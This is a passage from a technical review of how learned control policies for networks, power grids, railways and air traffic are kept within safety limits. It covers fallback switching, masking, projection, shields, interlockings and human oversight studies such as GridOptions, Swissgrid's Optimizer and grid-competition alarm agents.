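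| Demand | Learned policy | Optimisation program | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61% | 60% | 90% |
| 12 | 89% | 80% | 120% |
| 15 | 120% | 100% | 150% |

The learned policy overloads the first link once demand exceeds about 13.1. Shortest-path routing overloads it at any demand above 10, so switching to it would make the congestion worse. A Simplex monitor with this fallback would have to remove the policy before demand reached 10, while the policy was still working well. The optimisation program would prevent the overload at any demand up to 15.

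Manfredi and colleagues observed the same pattern in simulation. Shortest paths delivered significantly fewer packets than the learned policy on congested networks. On the GÉANT layout with all links working, every method did well even on the ten busiest days of the record, because the network was lightly loaded. An operator with enough spare capacity could therefore rely on shortest paths, but much of the appeal of traffic engineering is that it lets operators run links fuller.

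### Late switches, repeated switches and shared inputs

A monitor that waits for several warnings avoids false alarms but switches later. Waiting for three flagged steps in a row takes seconds in video streaming but 15 minutes on a grid with five-minute steps. In the power-line example, the load could rise by 9 points in that time. The fallback controller may also be slow. An exact optimisation can take minutes on a large WAN, so an operator would have to run it alongside the policy to have a recent answer ready.

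Switching back to the learned policy too early can start a cycle. If the policy pushes a line above 91%, the trusted controller takes over and brings the load down to 88%. A monitor with a single threshold then restores the policy, which pushes the load up again. The usual remedy is to restore the policy only after the load has stayed below a lower threshold, such as 80% for a full hour, though this keeps the policy out of use for longer. Manfredi and colleagues warn that switching between routing algorithms risks instability if conditions change often or an algorithm takes long to settle. Rotman and colleagues specify when to leave Pensieve but not when to return to it.

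A trusted method can also fail because it uses the same inputs as the policy. In the Google outage with the incomplete map, switching to another program that used the same map would have changed little.

Small errors in measured demand can make a linear program split traffic very differently. *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* describes a production WAN on which independent controllers each manage a region. Their estimates of demand differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs of sites, and the resulting mismatch in splits could load links to 30% above capacity. Adding a penalty on the square of each link's utilisation makes the solution change gradually with demand. In tests, this reduced the congestion from mismatched splits by a factor of 14, which makes the modified program a better candidate for a fallback controller. But if the monitors in different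 regions switched at different times, some regions would follow the neural network and others the program, and their splits might match even less well.

Traffic shares that engineers fix in advance need no live measurements, so they avoid the problem of shared inputs but cannot respond when a link loses capacity.

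## Enforcing limits that no decision may break

An operator can leave the learned policy in charge, rather than switching to a fallback controller, and block only the decisions that would break a hard constraint, such as a power line's thermal limit or the separation between trains. The easiest way to discourage such decisions is to subtract a penalty from the policy's reward each time it violates a constraint in training. This makes violations rare but does not rule them out, because a violation can still raise the total reward if it gains more than the penalty subtracts.

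Suppose a policy loses 100 points for an overload and gains 0.5 points more from a risky switching action than from the safe one. If the risky action overloads a line 0.4% of the time, its expected penalty is only 0.4 points, so a perfectly trained policy always chooses it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would make the policy avoid this action, but not one with the same gain that causes an overload 0.04% of the time.

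Tests may miss remaining violations. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 policies on a simple simulated navigation task and picked the five best. None of the five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that would make each one collide.

Four methods aim to exclude violations altogether, and each relies on a model of the network.

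| Method | What happens to a forbidden decision | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The policy cannot select it | The list of forbidden actions in each state |
| Projection | The nearest permitted decision replaces it | The formulas for the limits |
| Simulation check | A program tries it on a copy of the network and rejects it | The simulator and its forecast for the next step |
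| Shield | A separate component blocks or replaces it | The model of what could happen next, often over many steps |

The methods overlap in practice. A shield may work by masking, and some shields only simulate the next step.

### Removing forbidden actions

When a policy chooses from a list, masking leaves the forbidden actions out of the softmax calculation that turns its scores z into probabilities:

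p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)) for permitted a, and p(a) = 0 for forbidden a

where the sum runs over the permitted actions b. With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are normally 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first action is forbidden, the other two get 73% and 27%. The policy still chooses, but only among permitted actions. ReGuard's repair rules also remove options, but their purpose is to improve performance.

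Lin, Xiao and Liu, in *Constraint-Aware Probabilistic Packet Forwarding Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use masking to prevent routing loops, in which packets circle among the same routers. Their neural network sets the probability that a router forwards a packet to each of its neighbours. The router first removes all neighbours except those that are closer to the destination than it is, or equally close and farther from the source. A packet's distance to its destination therefore never grows, and whenever that distance stays the same, the distance from the source increases. The packet can never return to a router it has left, provided that all routers use the same up-to-date table of distances, which they may not do just after a link fails.

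In simulations on networks of 9, 36 and 58 nodes, this system generally delivered more packets than two learned methods without such a filter, and those methods fell far behind on the larger networks. But the system also used a different neural network, and Lin and colleagues report no test of the system without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown. The filter also prevents a packet from ever moving away from its destination to get around a congested link.

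### Moving an output to the nearest permitted one

Nobody can list every way of splitting traffic, so masking does not suit a policy that outputs fractions. Projection replaces the policy's output a with the closest permitted one:

P(a) = the a′ in A(s) that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

where A(s) is the set of permitted outputs in state s, and ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between the two.

The policy for the two parallel links, which have capacities of 10 and 5, sends a share of 0.5 + 0.02d of the demand d over the first link. At a demand of 14, it sends 10.9 units over the first link and 3.1 over the second. Projection changes this to the nearest permitted split, 10 and 4, which prevents the overload but leaves the first link completely full. An optimisation program would instead load both links to 93%. Because projection typically ends at the edge of the permitted range, even a slight error in the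 demand or capacity could still cause an overload. Designers can leave a margin by setting the limit somewhat below the real capacity.

Dividing all the traffic by the worst overload ratio takes less computation but can waste capacity. *NeuroRisk* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three links of capacity 1 and a fourth of capacity 100. All are full except one small link, which has been assigned 1.5 units. Dividing everything by 1.5 removes the excess 0.5 units but also takes 33 units off the large link. Scaling each path separately wastes less capacity, but it favours short paths, since a long path crosses more links and is more likely to meet a full one. A network needs some of those long paths as backups.

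NeuroRisk avoids the problem by changing what the neural network outputs. For each link, it divides the capacity among the paths that use that link, in shares that add up to 1. The traffic on path t is then

x(t) = min C(e) · y(t, e) over all links e on the path

where C(e) is the capacity of link e and y(t, e) is the path's share of it. If a path has 30% of a link with capacity 10 and 50% of a link with capacity 4, it has reserved 3 units and 2 units, so it carries 2. No path carries more than it has reserved on any link, so no link can exceed its capacity. The unused unit on the first link is wasted. To limit such waste, the neural network also sets a priority for each path, which raises or lowers its share on all its links together.

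Mao and colleagues tested this offline on two networks of 12 and 17 nodes, with many possible combinations of link failures. Expected throughput was 0.28% and 1.23% below the optimum from a conventional solver. An earlier neural method, FauTE, fell short by 33% and 71%, though it received less information about the failures. Keeping within capacity therefore need not reduce performance much, although the method can only keep within the capacities it is given.

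### Checking later steps as well

No simple formula separates permitted topology actions from forbidden ones. A simulation check applies the proposed action to a copy of the grid, calculates the line loads for the next step and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. This catches immediate overloads, but a system can be within every limit when a later violation can no longer be avoided. For example, a train may not yet have passed a red signal but already be moving too fast to stop before it.

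*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a shield can account for this. A program lists every state that breaks a limit. It then adds every state from which events could lead to a listed state whatever the policy does, and repeats this step until there are none left to add. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a listed state. If the model is right and the system starts in an unlisted state, the system never breaks a limit.

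This version treats the surroundings as an opponent and excludes any action that could cause harm, however unlikely. A more lenient version calculates the probability of breaking a limit within a set number of steps, assuming the safest possible choices after the action, and permits the action if that probability is at most ε. Both versions need a model of the states and how they change. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Leaving out anything that does not affect safety, such as the cost of electricity, helps keep the model small.

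### Routes that always meet a deadline

The method of Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, in *Hard-Real-Time Routing in Probabilistic Graphs to Minimize Expected Delay*, shows the same idea on a problem small enough to work by hand. A vehicle or a message has to reach its destination by a fixed deadline. The method knows the longest time that each road could take. It permits a road only if

time already used + worst case for the road + worst case for the safest onward route ≤ deadline

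Suppose a vehicle has 10 minutes left, and one road takes at most 6 minutes to reach a junction from which the safest onward route takes at most 5. The method bars this road because the total could reach 11 minutes, even if the trip usually takes only 4. It permits another road where the two stretches take at most 5 and 4 minutes, for a total of 9. If the vehicle then covers the first stretch in 2 minutes, it reaches the junction with 8 minutes left instead of 5, and the method may permit roads that were too risky before.

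Learning decides only among the permitted roads. For each junction, amount of time left and road, the program keeps an estimate Q of the average time to the destination. After each stretch, it updates the estimate:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (time the stretch took + best Q at the next junction)

where α sets how fast the estimate changes. If the old estimate is 7 minutes, the stretch takes 3, the best estimate from the next junction is 2 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.8 minutes. A wrong estimate can make the trip slower than necessary but cannot make it late.

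Agrawal and colleagues illustrate what there is to learn with a trip to the airport that must take no more than 60 minutes. Two roads leave home, both with an average of 20 minutes and a worst case of 30. From the end of either, the traveller can take a main road, which takes 30 minutes, or a back road, which takes 10 on average but 50 at worst. The back road is therefore permitted only if the trip so far has taken 10 minutes or less. The northern road out of home takes either 15 or 30 minutes, so the back road is never an option and the average total is 50 minutes. The southern road takes 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability, so the traveller can use the back road half the time and the average total falls to 40 minutes. The averages and worst cases alone would not have shown which road was better.

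On random simulated graphs with up to 40 nodes, every method that Agrawal and colleagues compared met the deadlines, and theirs had the lowest average delays. Their method stores its estimates in a table, not a neural network, but the same check could also filter a neural policy's choices. However, the pseudo-code for the learning step leaves out the road's own worst case and compares the time left only with the worst case from the next junction. A literal copy would allow the 6-minute road in the example above, because the 5-minute worst case from the next junction is less than the 10 minutes left.

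The guarantee also depends on reliable worst-case times. Few people could give a maximum travel time for a city street that accounts for accidents and closures. Such a bound is more credible for a communication link with reserved capacity.

### A grid controller with a runtime shield

Malik combines a learned policy with a shield for the simulated power grid in Grid2Op. The upper layer, a neural network trained with PPO, proposes an action from a short list. According to the appendix, the options are doing nothing or disconnecting a single line. The lower layer simulates the proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed its limit.

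The paper gives two accounts of what happens after a veto. In the main text, the shield searches a small set of precomputed actions and picks the safe one that changes the fewest controls relative to the proposal, which is a form of projection. In the appendix, the shield does nothing, which is not always safe because a line may already be overloaded.

The stress test forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid. The table gives averages over 20 runs, each lasting up to 200 steps (about 17 hours).

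| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain PPO policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-layer policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the plain policy's survival time, but the average peak load was still 114% of the limit. The shield therefore did not enforce the limit, although the paper describes safety as a "hard" property that holds whatever the policy does. An outage can overload a line before the policy acts, and then there may be no single action that brings the load back down within one step.

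The two-layer controller did much better, but its shield intervened only once in four runs on average. Most of its advantage must therefore come from the policy or its choice of actions, although the stress results don't test this directly because they include no two-layer policy without a shield. A shield also cannot make up for poorly chosen actions. Even without a forced outage, a shielded controller that proposed random actions survived only 102 steps, compared with 164 for the unshielded PPO policy.

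Malik also tested the controller on grids it had not trained on. On one, it survived 190 of 200 steps with an average peak load of 84%. On a much larger 118-bus grid, it survived all 200 steps with a peak of 87%. Every other version also survived all 200 steps on the larger grid, including the plain policy without a shield, which had a peak of 88%. This contradicts the paper's statement that plain policies also broke down on the large grid. The test was evidently too easy to show whether the shield helps on unfamiliar grids. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, which is another reason to treat its results as preliminary.

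### Protection that works without the policy

Railways, traffic lights and power grids already have equipment that enforces some limits no matter who or what makes the decisions. This equipment has its own sensors and follows simple fixed rules, so a false observation that affects the policy does not automatically affect the equipment.

On a railway, the interlocking enforces these limits. When a dispatcher or a program requests a route for a train, the interlocking checks that the track is free, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked in the right position and that no other route conflicts with this one. It clears the signal only if all three conditions are met, and it keeps the route locked until the train has passed. Engineers design it to fail safely, so a broken track sensor normally makes a section appear occupied.

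In North America, the cabinet beside a signalled intersection contains a conflict monitor, separate from the controller that times the lights. It measures the voltages that reach the lamps and compares them with a list of movements that may have a green light together. If conflicting movements have green lights together for about half a second, the monitor switches the whole intersection to flashing lights, usually red, which drivers treat as a stop sign. The false vehicle in the I-SIG attack could make queues longer, but a working monitor would stop it from causing conflicting greens.

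Protective relays do a similar job on the power grid. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault, often within a tenth of a second and without control room approval. But the relay protects the line, not the customers' supply. In the August 2003 blackout, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no short circuit, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

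The internet has no equivalent device, and there is less need for one because a link cannot physically carry more than its capacity. Excess packets wait in a queue, and any that arrive when it is full are dropped.

Modern interlockings and relays are computers, sometimes networked, so an operator has to make sure that no single fault or intruder can reach both the policy and the protection.

### Trains that are safe but stuck

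Deutsche Bahn uses a learned policy in rail dispatching, but only to suggest options to dispatchers. *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) describes an assistant that was trained by deep reinforcement learning in a simulator and is used in the control centres of Deutsche Bahn's regional train company in Stuttgart and Munich. Pitane Blue (2023) reported that a tool of this kind had avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in 2022 on the suburban networks of Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main area. Avoided delay is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the same day without the tool.

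The company that runs the tracks uses a different assistant, ADA-PMB, built around mathematical optimisation. In 2023 it covered about 950 trains a day near Stuttgart and recommended track changes, places to overtake and the order in which trains merge, as slides by Richta (2023) show. By 2025 it was running in four pilot regions.

Interlocking prevents collisions whichever tool makes the suggestion, but it does not prevent a poor order of trains. Suppose that trains must be 3 minutes apart and that a freight train, which needs 20 minutes for a section of track, is ready to leave. Four passenger trains that need 8 minutes each are due 3, 6, 9 and 12 minutes later. The interlocking permits the freight train to go first or to wait until all four have passed. If it goes first, each passenger train arrives 12 minutes late, a total of 48 minutes. If it waits, it is 15 minutes late and no other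 train is delayed.

An interlocking can also permit a deadlock. For example, two eastbound trains might be standing side by side in a passing loop, a short two-track stretch of a single-track line. A dispatcher then sends a westbound train towards the loop along the empty single track from the east, and the interlocking lets it run as far as the signal outside the loop. The westbound train cannot enter because both tracks are occupied, and the eastbound trains cannot leave because the westbound train is in their way. No trains have collided, but all three are stuck until one backs up, and every train behind them has to wait.

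Researchers study this problem in Flatland, a simulator that *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* lists as one setting for research on rerouting trains with reinforcement learning. Flatland lays out tracks on a grid and prevents trains from entering an occupied cell. Trains cannot normally reverse, so two that meet head-on on a single track stay there for the rest of the run and block any trains behind them. A policy can therefore finish a run with no collisions but hardly any trains at their destinations.

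A shield could prevent the deadlock in the passing loop by holding the westbound train until a track in the loop is free. The shield would need a model of where every train in the area needs to go, whereas the interlocking only needs information about the route in question. Könighofer and colleagues add that "the train eventually arrives" is harder to enforce than "the trains never collide", because no finite delay proves that a train will never arrive. A shield can forbid states in which arrival has become impossible, but the policy must still keep the trains moving. A deadline makes the requirement enforceable, at least in principle, since a train that has not arrived after two hours has broken a two-hour limit.

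### Lost performance and missing options

Strict limits can rule out good decisions along with bad ones. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With a shield that allowed no risk of a crash, it flew a long way around a building and earned less reward. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more than it did with no shield. A risk of 3% would be far too high for trains, but a limit of zero may leave a railway with very few options in a storm.

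Enforcement also takes computing time. Corsi and colleagues found that their shield eliminated collisions but made each decision 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the decisions. They therefore used formal verification to identify the inputs for which the policy is provably safe and ran the shield only on the rest. A fortyfold slowdown would hardly matter for a grid policy that takes a millisecond to run and acts every five minutes, but it could rule out a shield for a router that handles millions of packets a second.

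Sometimes no permitted action exists. If 16 units of traffic must cross two links with a total capacity of 15, every split overloads at least one link. Könighofer and colleagues recommend choosing a response in advance, such as braking or taking the least dangerous action available. A railway can stop its trains, a traffic signal can flash red, and a router can drop packets. These responses are disruptive but mostly safe. A power grid has no such resting state, so its operator may have to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. A policy that can only switch lines cannot do this.

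### Wrong models and harmful combinations

A shield checks actions against a model, so it will approve the wrong ones if that model uses an outdated capacity or the same false measurements as the policy. Malik's tests could not expose such errors, because the shield made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid. Malik acknowledges that on a real grid the shield would need a fast approximation. Writing about Deutsche Bahn's experience in the second part of *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb*, Richta (2025) warns that extra data checks usually catch only some errors, so designers have to plan safety mechanisms in proportion to the risk.

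Even with a perfect model, decisions that each pass the check can add up to a violation. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, the policy can choose at each step between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield checks only whether the policy could still stay within 10% from now on. It always could, by taking the risk once and then choosing safe actions. The shield therefore permits the risky action at every step, and a policy that takes it all four times has a 34% risk of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344). A shield could instead track the risk already taken, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

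Something similar can happen on a power grid, even with no probabilities involved. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry a total of 90 megawatts. A policy disconnects one line to improve the flows elsewhere, and the other two carry 45 each. Later it disconnects another, and the last line carries all 90. Both actions pass a check on line loads, but losing the last line would now cut the connection. To catch the second action, the check would also have to simulate the loss of each remaining component, as the N-1 rule requires. On a grid with thousands of lines, that means thousands of simulations for every action the policy proposes.

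## Human oversight in control rooms

Shields and interlockings block only the dangers that engineers foresaw. For other dangers, operators rely on dispatchers and air traffic controllers, who may approve each action before it takes effect, supervise a system that acts by itself and intervene if something looks wrong, or review its decisions afterwards. Which of these is possible depends mainly on how long a decision can wait.

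A router forwards a packet in less than a millisecond, so nobody can approve its choice or stop a bad one. Central traffic engineering makes a decision about every five minutes, which leaves time to switch to a fallback controller. But nobody could properly check 288 sets of traffic splits a day, each covering thousands of demands. Grid policies also make a decision about every five minutes, but many rarely act. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winner of that year's grid competition took 23.5 actions a week on average. A dispatcher could approve that many, provided the line can safely stay overloaded during the review.

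| Decision | Time available | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding a packet | Under a millisecond | Approve the rules beforehand and review records afterwards |
| Splitting traffic on a WAN | About five minutes | Supervise and switch to a fallback controller |
| Relieving an overloaded power line | Minutes | Approve a simple action, or supervise |
| Planning the next day's grid layout | Hours | Compare several plans and approve one |
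| Spreading flights to avoid crowded airspace | Up to seven days | Review and change the recommendations |

The last row comes from *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, which points out that planning this far ahead gives people ample time to review what a program recommends.

Effective oversight requires more than a person's presence. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that noticing a problem requires the right information, the ability to spot the relevant part of it, and a correct interpretation. Intervening then requires authority, skill and an action that still works at that point. They warn that without these, people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single decisions from slower work, in which developers look for trends over days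 or weeks and retrain the system. This slower review may prevent later blackouts, though it comes too late to stop the one that prompted it.

### GridOptions: several plans for the next day

GridOptions, the support tool at the Dutch operator TenneT, leaves every decision to a person. On the evening before each day, dispatchers check whether the forecast flows would overload any lines. The tool's first version proposes topology actions for part of the 110-kilovolt grid, with nine controllable substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it builds its plans:

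1. A fast approximate calculation finds the line loads for every permitted layout at every time step of the day, both with everything in service and after the loss of any single component.
2. A filter discards layouts that would overload a line and favours those that stay usable for many hours.
3. The program builds a graph in which each node is one layout at one time and each edge has a cost, a weighted sum of line loads and switching effort. The cheapest path through the graph is a plan for the whole day. Repeating the search with random weights gives plans with different trade-offs.
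4. The program groups similar plans, keeps 20 to 30 good and varied ones, and recalculates their line loads with the simulator that dispatchers already use.

None of these steps uses a neural network, although TenneT describes the tool as AI-based. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up.

The dispatcher sees a table that lists, for each plan, the highest line load in each hour and the number of substations to switch. One plan might remove every overload but require switching at four substations, while another might require switching at only two but leave a slight overload in one hour. The dispatcher can thus weigh the evidence for and against each plan instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. Simple plans often lowered the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%.

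Dispatchers can wait about an hour for results, but computing new plans every day could take longer. They would also have to understand each new plan thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist, which it updates perhaps once a month after discussing new plans with the dispatchers. This probably reduces line loads less than daily plans could, but it gives dispatchers time to study the plans before using them.

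In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, who are senior dispatchers. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three then carried out broader tasks on their own and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Score (0 to 100) |
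|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |

Nobody failed a task, and four of the eight participants needed no help. The second round is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose two of its three participants for their excellent results in the first. A workload of zero also suggests the tasks were much easier than control room work on a difficult evening.

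More importantly, the test never included a poor proposal from the tool, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that dispatchers can find and read the plans, but not whether they would reject a bad one. TenneT's developers expect a choice of plans to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer: action without approval

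The Swiss transmission operator, Swissgrid, has gone further and lets a program called Optimizer act without approval. Optimizer activates control energy, which is extra or reduced generation or consumption that Swissgrid buys at short notice to keep supply equal to demand and the frequency at 50 hertz. It doesn't switch lines or change the grid's layout, so it is not a learned routing policy, but it is one of the few programs described as AI that act by themselves in a grid control room.

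At first, the Optimizer only made recommendations to control room staff. Steiner's article on Swissgrid's website, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control room to increase its use, and then automated the task between January and May 2025. The program now forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. Staff keep an overview and regularly check the results.

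Steiner's account illustrates a risk of requiring human approval for each action. If approval takes too long on a busy shift, staff may ignore the tool, and the operator may respond by removing the approval step.

The article does not specify how much energy the Optimizer may activate, when it hands back control, or how staff can override it. Swissgrid presumably has rules for this, but outsiders cannot judge from the article how quickly a dispatcher could stop a bad activation. The article also does not state whether the program contains a neural network. Swissgrid's job advertisement for an *ML & Optimization Engineer* is weak evidence that it combines machine learning with conventional optimisation.

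Swissgrid (2026) reports in a German-language press release that activations of one type of control energy fell by 22% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. It credits the new tool with part of the fall. The tool's contribution is unclear because it went live only in May and market participants had also improved their forecasts of solar power. The figure does not show how often staff had to correct the tool.

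### Agents that must warn people before they fail

Supervision is easier if a policy can warn the dispatcher in time. Marot and colleagues built a round of the grid competition around this idea in 2021. Agents ran part of a simulated 118-bus grid for 24 separate weeks and could raise an alarm for one of three regions when they predicted that they would fail.

To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, which stands for the dispatcher's limited attention. An alarm costs 1 point. The budget grows by 1.5 points a day while the agent stays silent, up to a maximum of 3, and an agent with less than 1 point cannot raise an alarm. An alarm counts only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and its score is

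100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

where m is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. The organisers judged 35 minutes ideal for a dispatcher to study the problem and decide. A week without a blackout scores the full 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm scores −200. The alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid the other 70%.

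By this formula, an alarm for the wrong region 45 minutes before a blackout earns 40 points, but such an alarm scores 56 in the paper's results. All the published scores for valid alarms fit a more lenient version that squares the fraction, so the competition evidently used that version.

The winner, Xd_silly, combined a neural network that predicts line loads with simulation of the most promising sequences of actions. It raised an alarm if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. The runner-up relied mainly on expert rules and simulation, and used a learned model to help time its alarms.

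| | Xd_silly | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Five warnings before eight blackouts is far better than chance. An agent that used its whole budget on randomly timed alarms would have one in the right 50 minutes only about 5% of the time. But Xd_silly kept the grid running for about 132 days, so at 0.63 alarms a day it must have raised roughly 80 alarms, of which at most a handful came at the right time before a blackout. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but a dispatcher would have had to look into all of them. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine blackouts with a valid alarm had an alarm for the right region.

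A further experiment suggests that a more capable agent's failures are harder to predict. Marot and colleagues attached a simple alarm rule to an agent that never acts and to an expert agent that relies on simulation. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios for the idle agent and 10 for the expert. An improved rule, which also simulated line losses in advance, raised these numbers to 21 and 13. With the idle agent, an overload leads predictably to a blackout. The expert agent resolved many overloads, so the rule used up its alarm budget on them and had none left for the failures that mattered.

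No people took part in the simulation. The budget is a guess at how much attention a person can give. Alarms had no effect on the simulation, so the scores do not show whether a dispatcher could have prevented the blackout. Marot and colleagues conclude that even the best two agents are not yet trustworthy enough.

### Air traffic agents under a trainee's assessment

People can also judge a system before it goes into service. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the first practical assessment that trainees take at NATS, the British air traffic service. An instructor watches the agent in three simulated half-hour exercises it has not seen before and grades it on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then turns the reports into an overall grade for each skill. The researchers left out radio communication and human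 factors such as resilience after a mistake.

The two agents tested were Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses an optimisation program to plan each aircraft's path. Neither is a neural network.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
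| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety failures are the most useful result because a program that counted violations would have missed them and given both agents a perfect score. Aircraft never came closer than the required 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. The instructors apply a stricter standard, under which each instruction should leave aircraft safe even if the controller gives no further ones. For example, if one aircraft has to climb through another's level, a controller might first stop it 1,000 feet below. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

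A policy trained only to avoid violations could learn the same habit, and the habit would not show up in its reward. Developers also learned from the written comments what to fix. After the first round, they changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, and its planning grade improved.

Human judgement is not perfectly consistent. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is well above chance, and the instructors were as consistent when grading machines as when grading human trainees. A 90-minute test can also miss serious mistakes. An agent that makes one every ten hours on average would have about an 86% chance of making none during the test. The simulator used for the assessment can support longer trials, and according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026),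 controllers can question an agent during a run, intervene and replay what happened.

### AI4REALNET's test protocol

The AI4REALNET project plans comparable tests for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. CORDIS reports that the project's protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. The indicators cover technical performance as well as people's workload, trust and experience with the system. Some scenarios include simulated failures and cyberattacks. The project considers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control.

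The human part of the project has produced little evidence so far. *AINETUS*, Bessa's early 2026 presentation of the project's software, described a plan to combine the components, including alarms that predict when an agent will fail, at the French operator RTE that April. As of May 2026, the project's publication list on CORDIS included the 2025 GridOptions study but no human trial from 2026. The project runs until March 2027, so results may still come.

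### Over-reliance, lost skill and short reaction times

Even a good dispatcher can struggle to catch rare errors. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. A dispatcher who spots 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones will stop 8 bad actions, let 2 through and reject about 50 good ones. About six in seven rejections are therefore mistakes. A dispatcher who notices this may scrutinize proposals less and less. If the detection rate drops to 30%, the dispatcher will approve 7 of the 10 bad actions.

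Experiments on this tendency, known as automation bias, give mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own work, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. This is encouraging for control rooms, but the examples come from fields such as medicine, where an expert typically examines one case at a time, whereas a dispatcher may watch a system that works well for weeks.

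Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers a program that pointed out aircraft on conflicting courses. When the program was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when it missed a conflict, controllers were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the program.

Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Two incidents on live networks give this some support. During CrossCheck's trial, Google's staff took most of three days to notice the doubled demands. On the day of the August 2003 blackout, the alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and its dispatchers did not realise this for over an hour, while three major lines failed. Both systems were conventional, but a dispatcher who waits for a learned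 policy to raise an alarm would depend on that alarm in the same way.

Loss of skill is harder to measure because it can take years. Suppose a control room with ten dispatchers has five overloads a day, and a policy handles 98% of them. That leaves the room with one overload every ten days, so each dispatcher handles one about every 100 days, and it is one that the policy could not solve. Maritime professionals surveyed in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) named over-reliance and loss of expertise among their concerns about an assistant for avoiding collisions at sea. The survey did not test their skills.

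The short time available to react is the firmest limit on human oversight. In the earlier example, a power line's load could rise by 3 percentage points every five minutes, and an automatic fallback controller had to take over by 91% of the line's limit. A dispatcher who needs 35 minutes, the competition's ideal, would have to receive the alarm by 79%, because the load could rise by 21 points in that time. On a busy grid, many lines may exceed 79% every day. The operator would then have to accept frequent alarms or rely on automatic protection for the first half hour.

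### What interfaces and training can change

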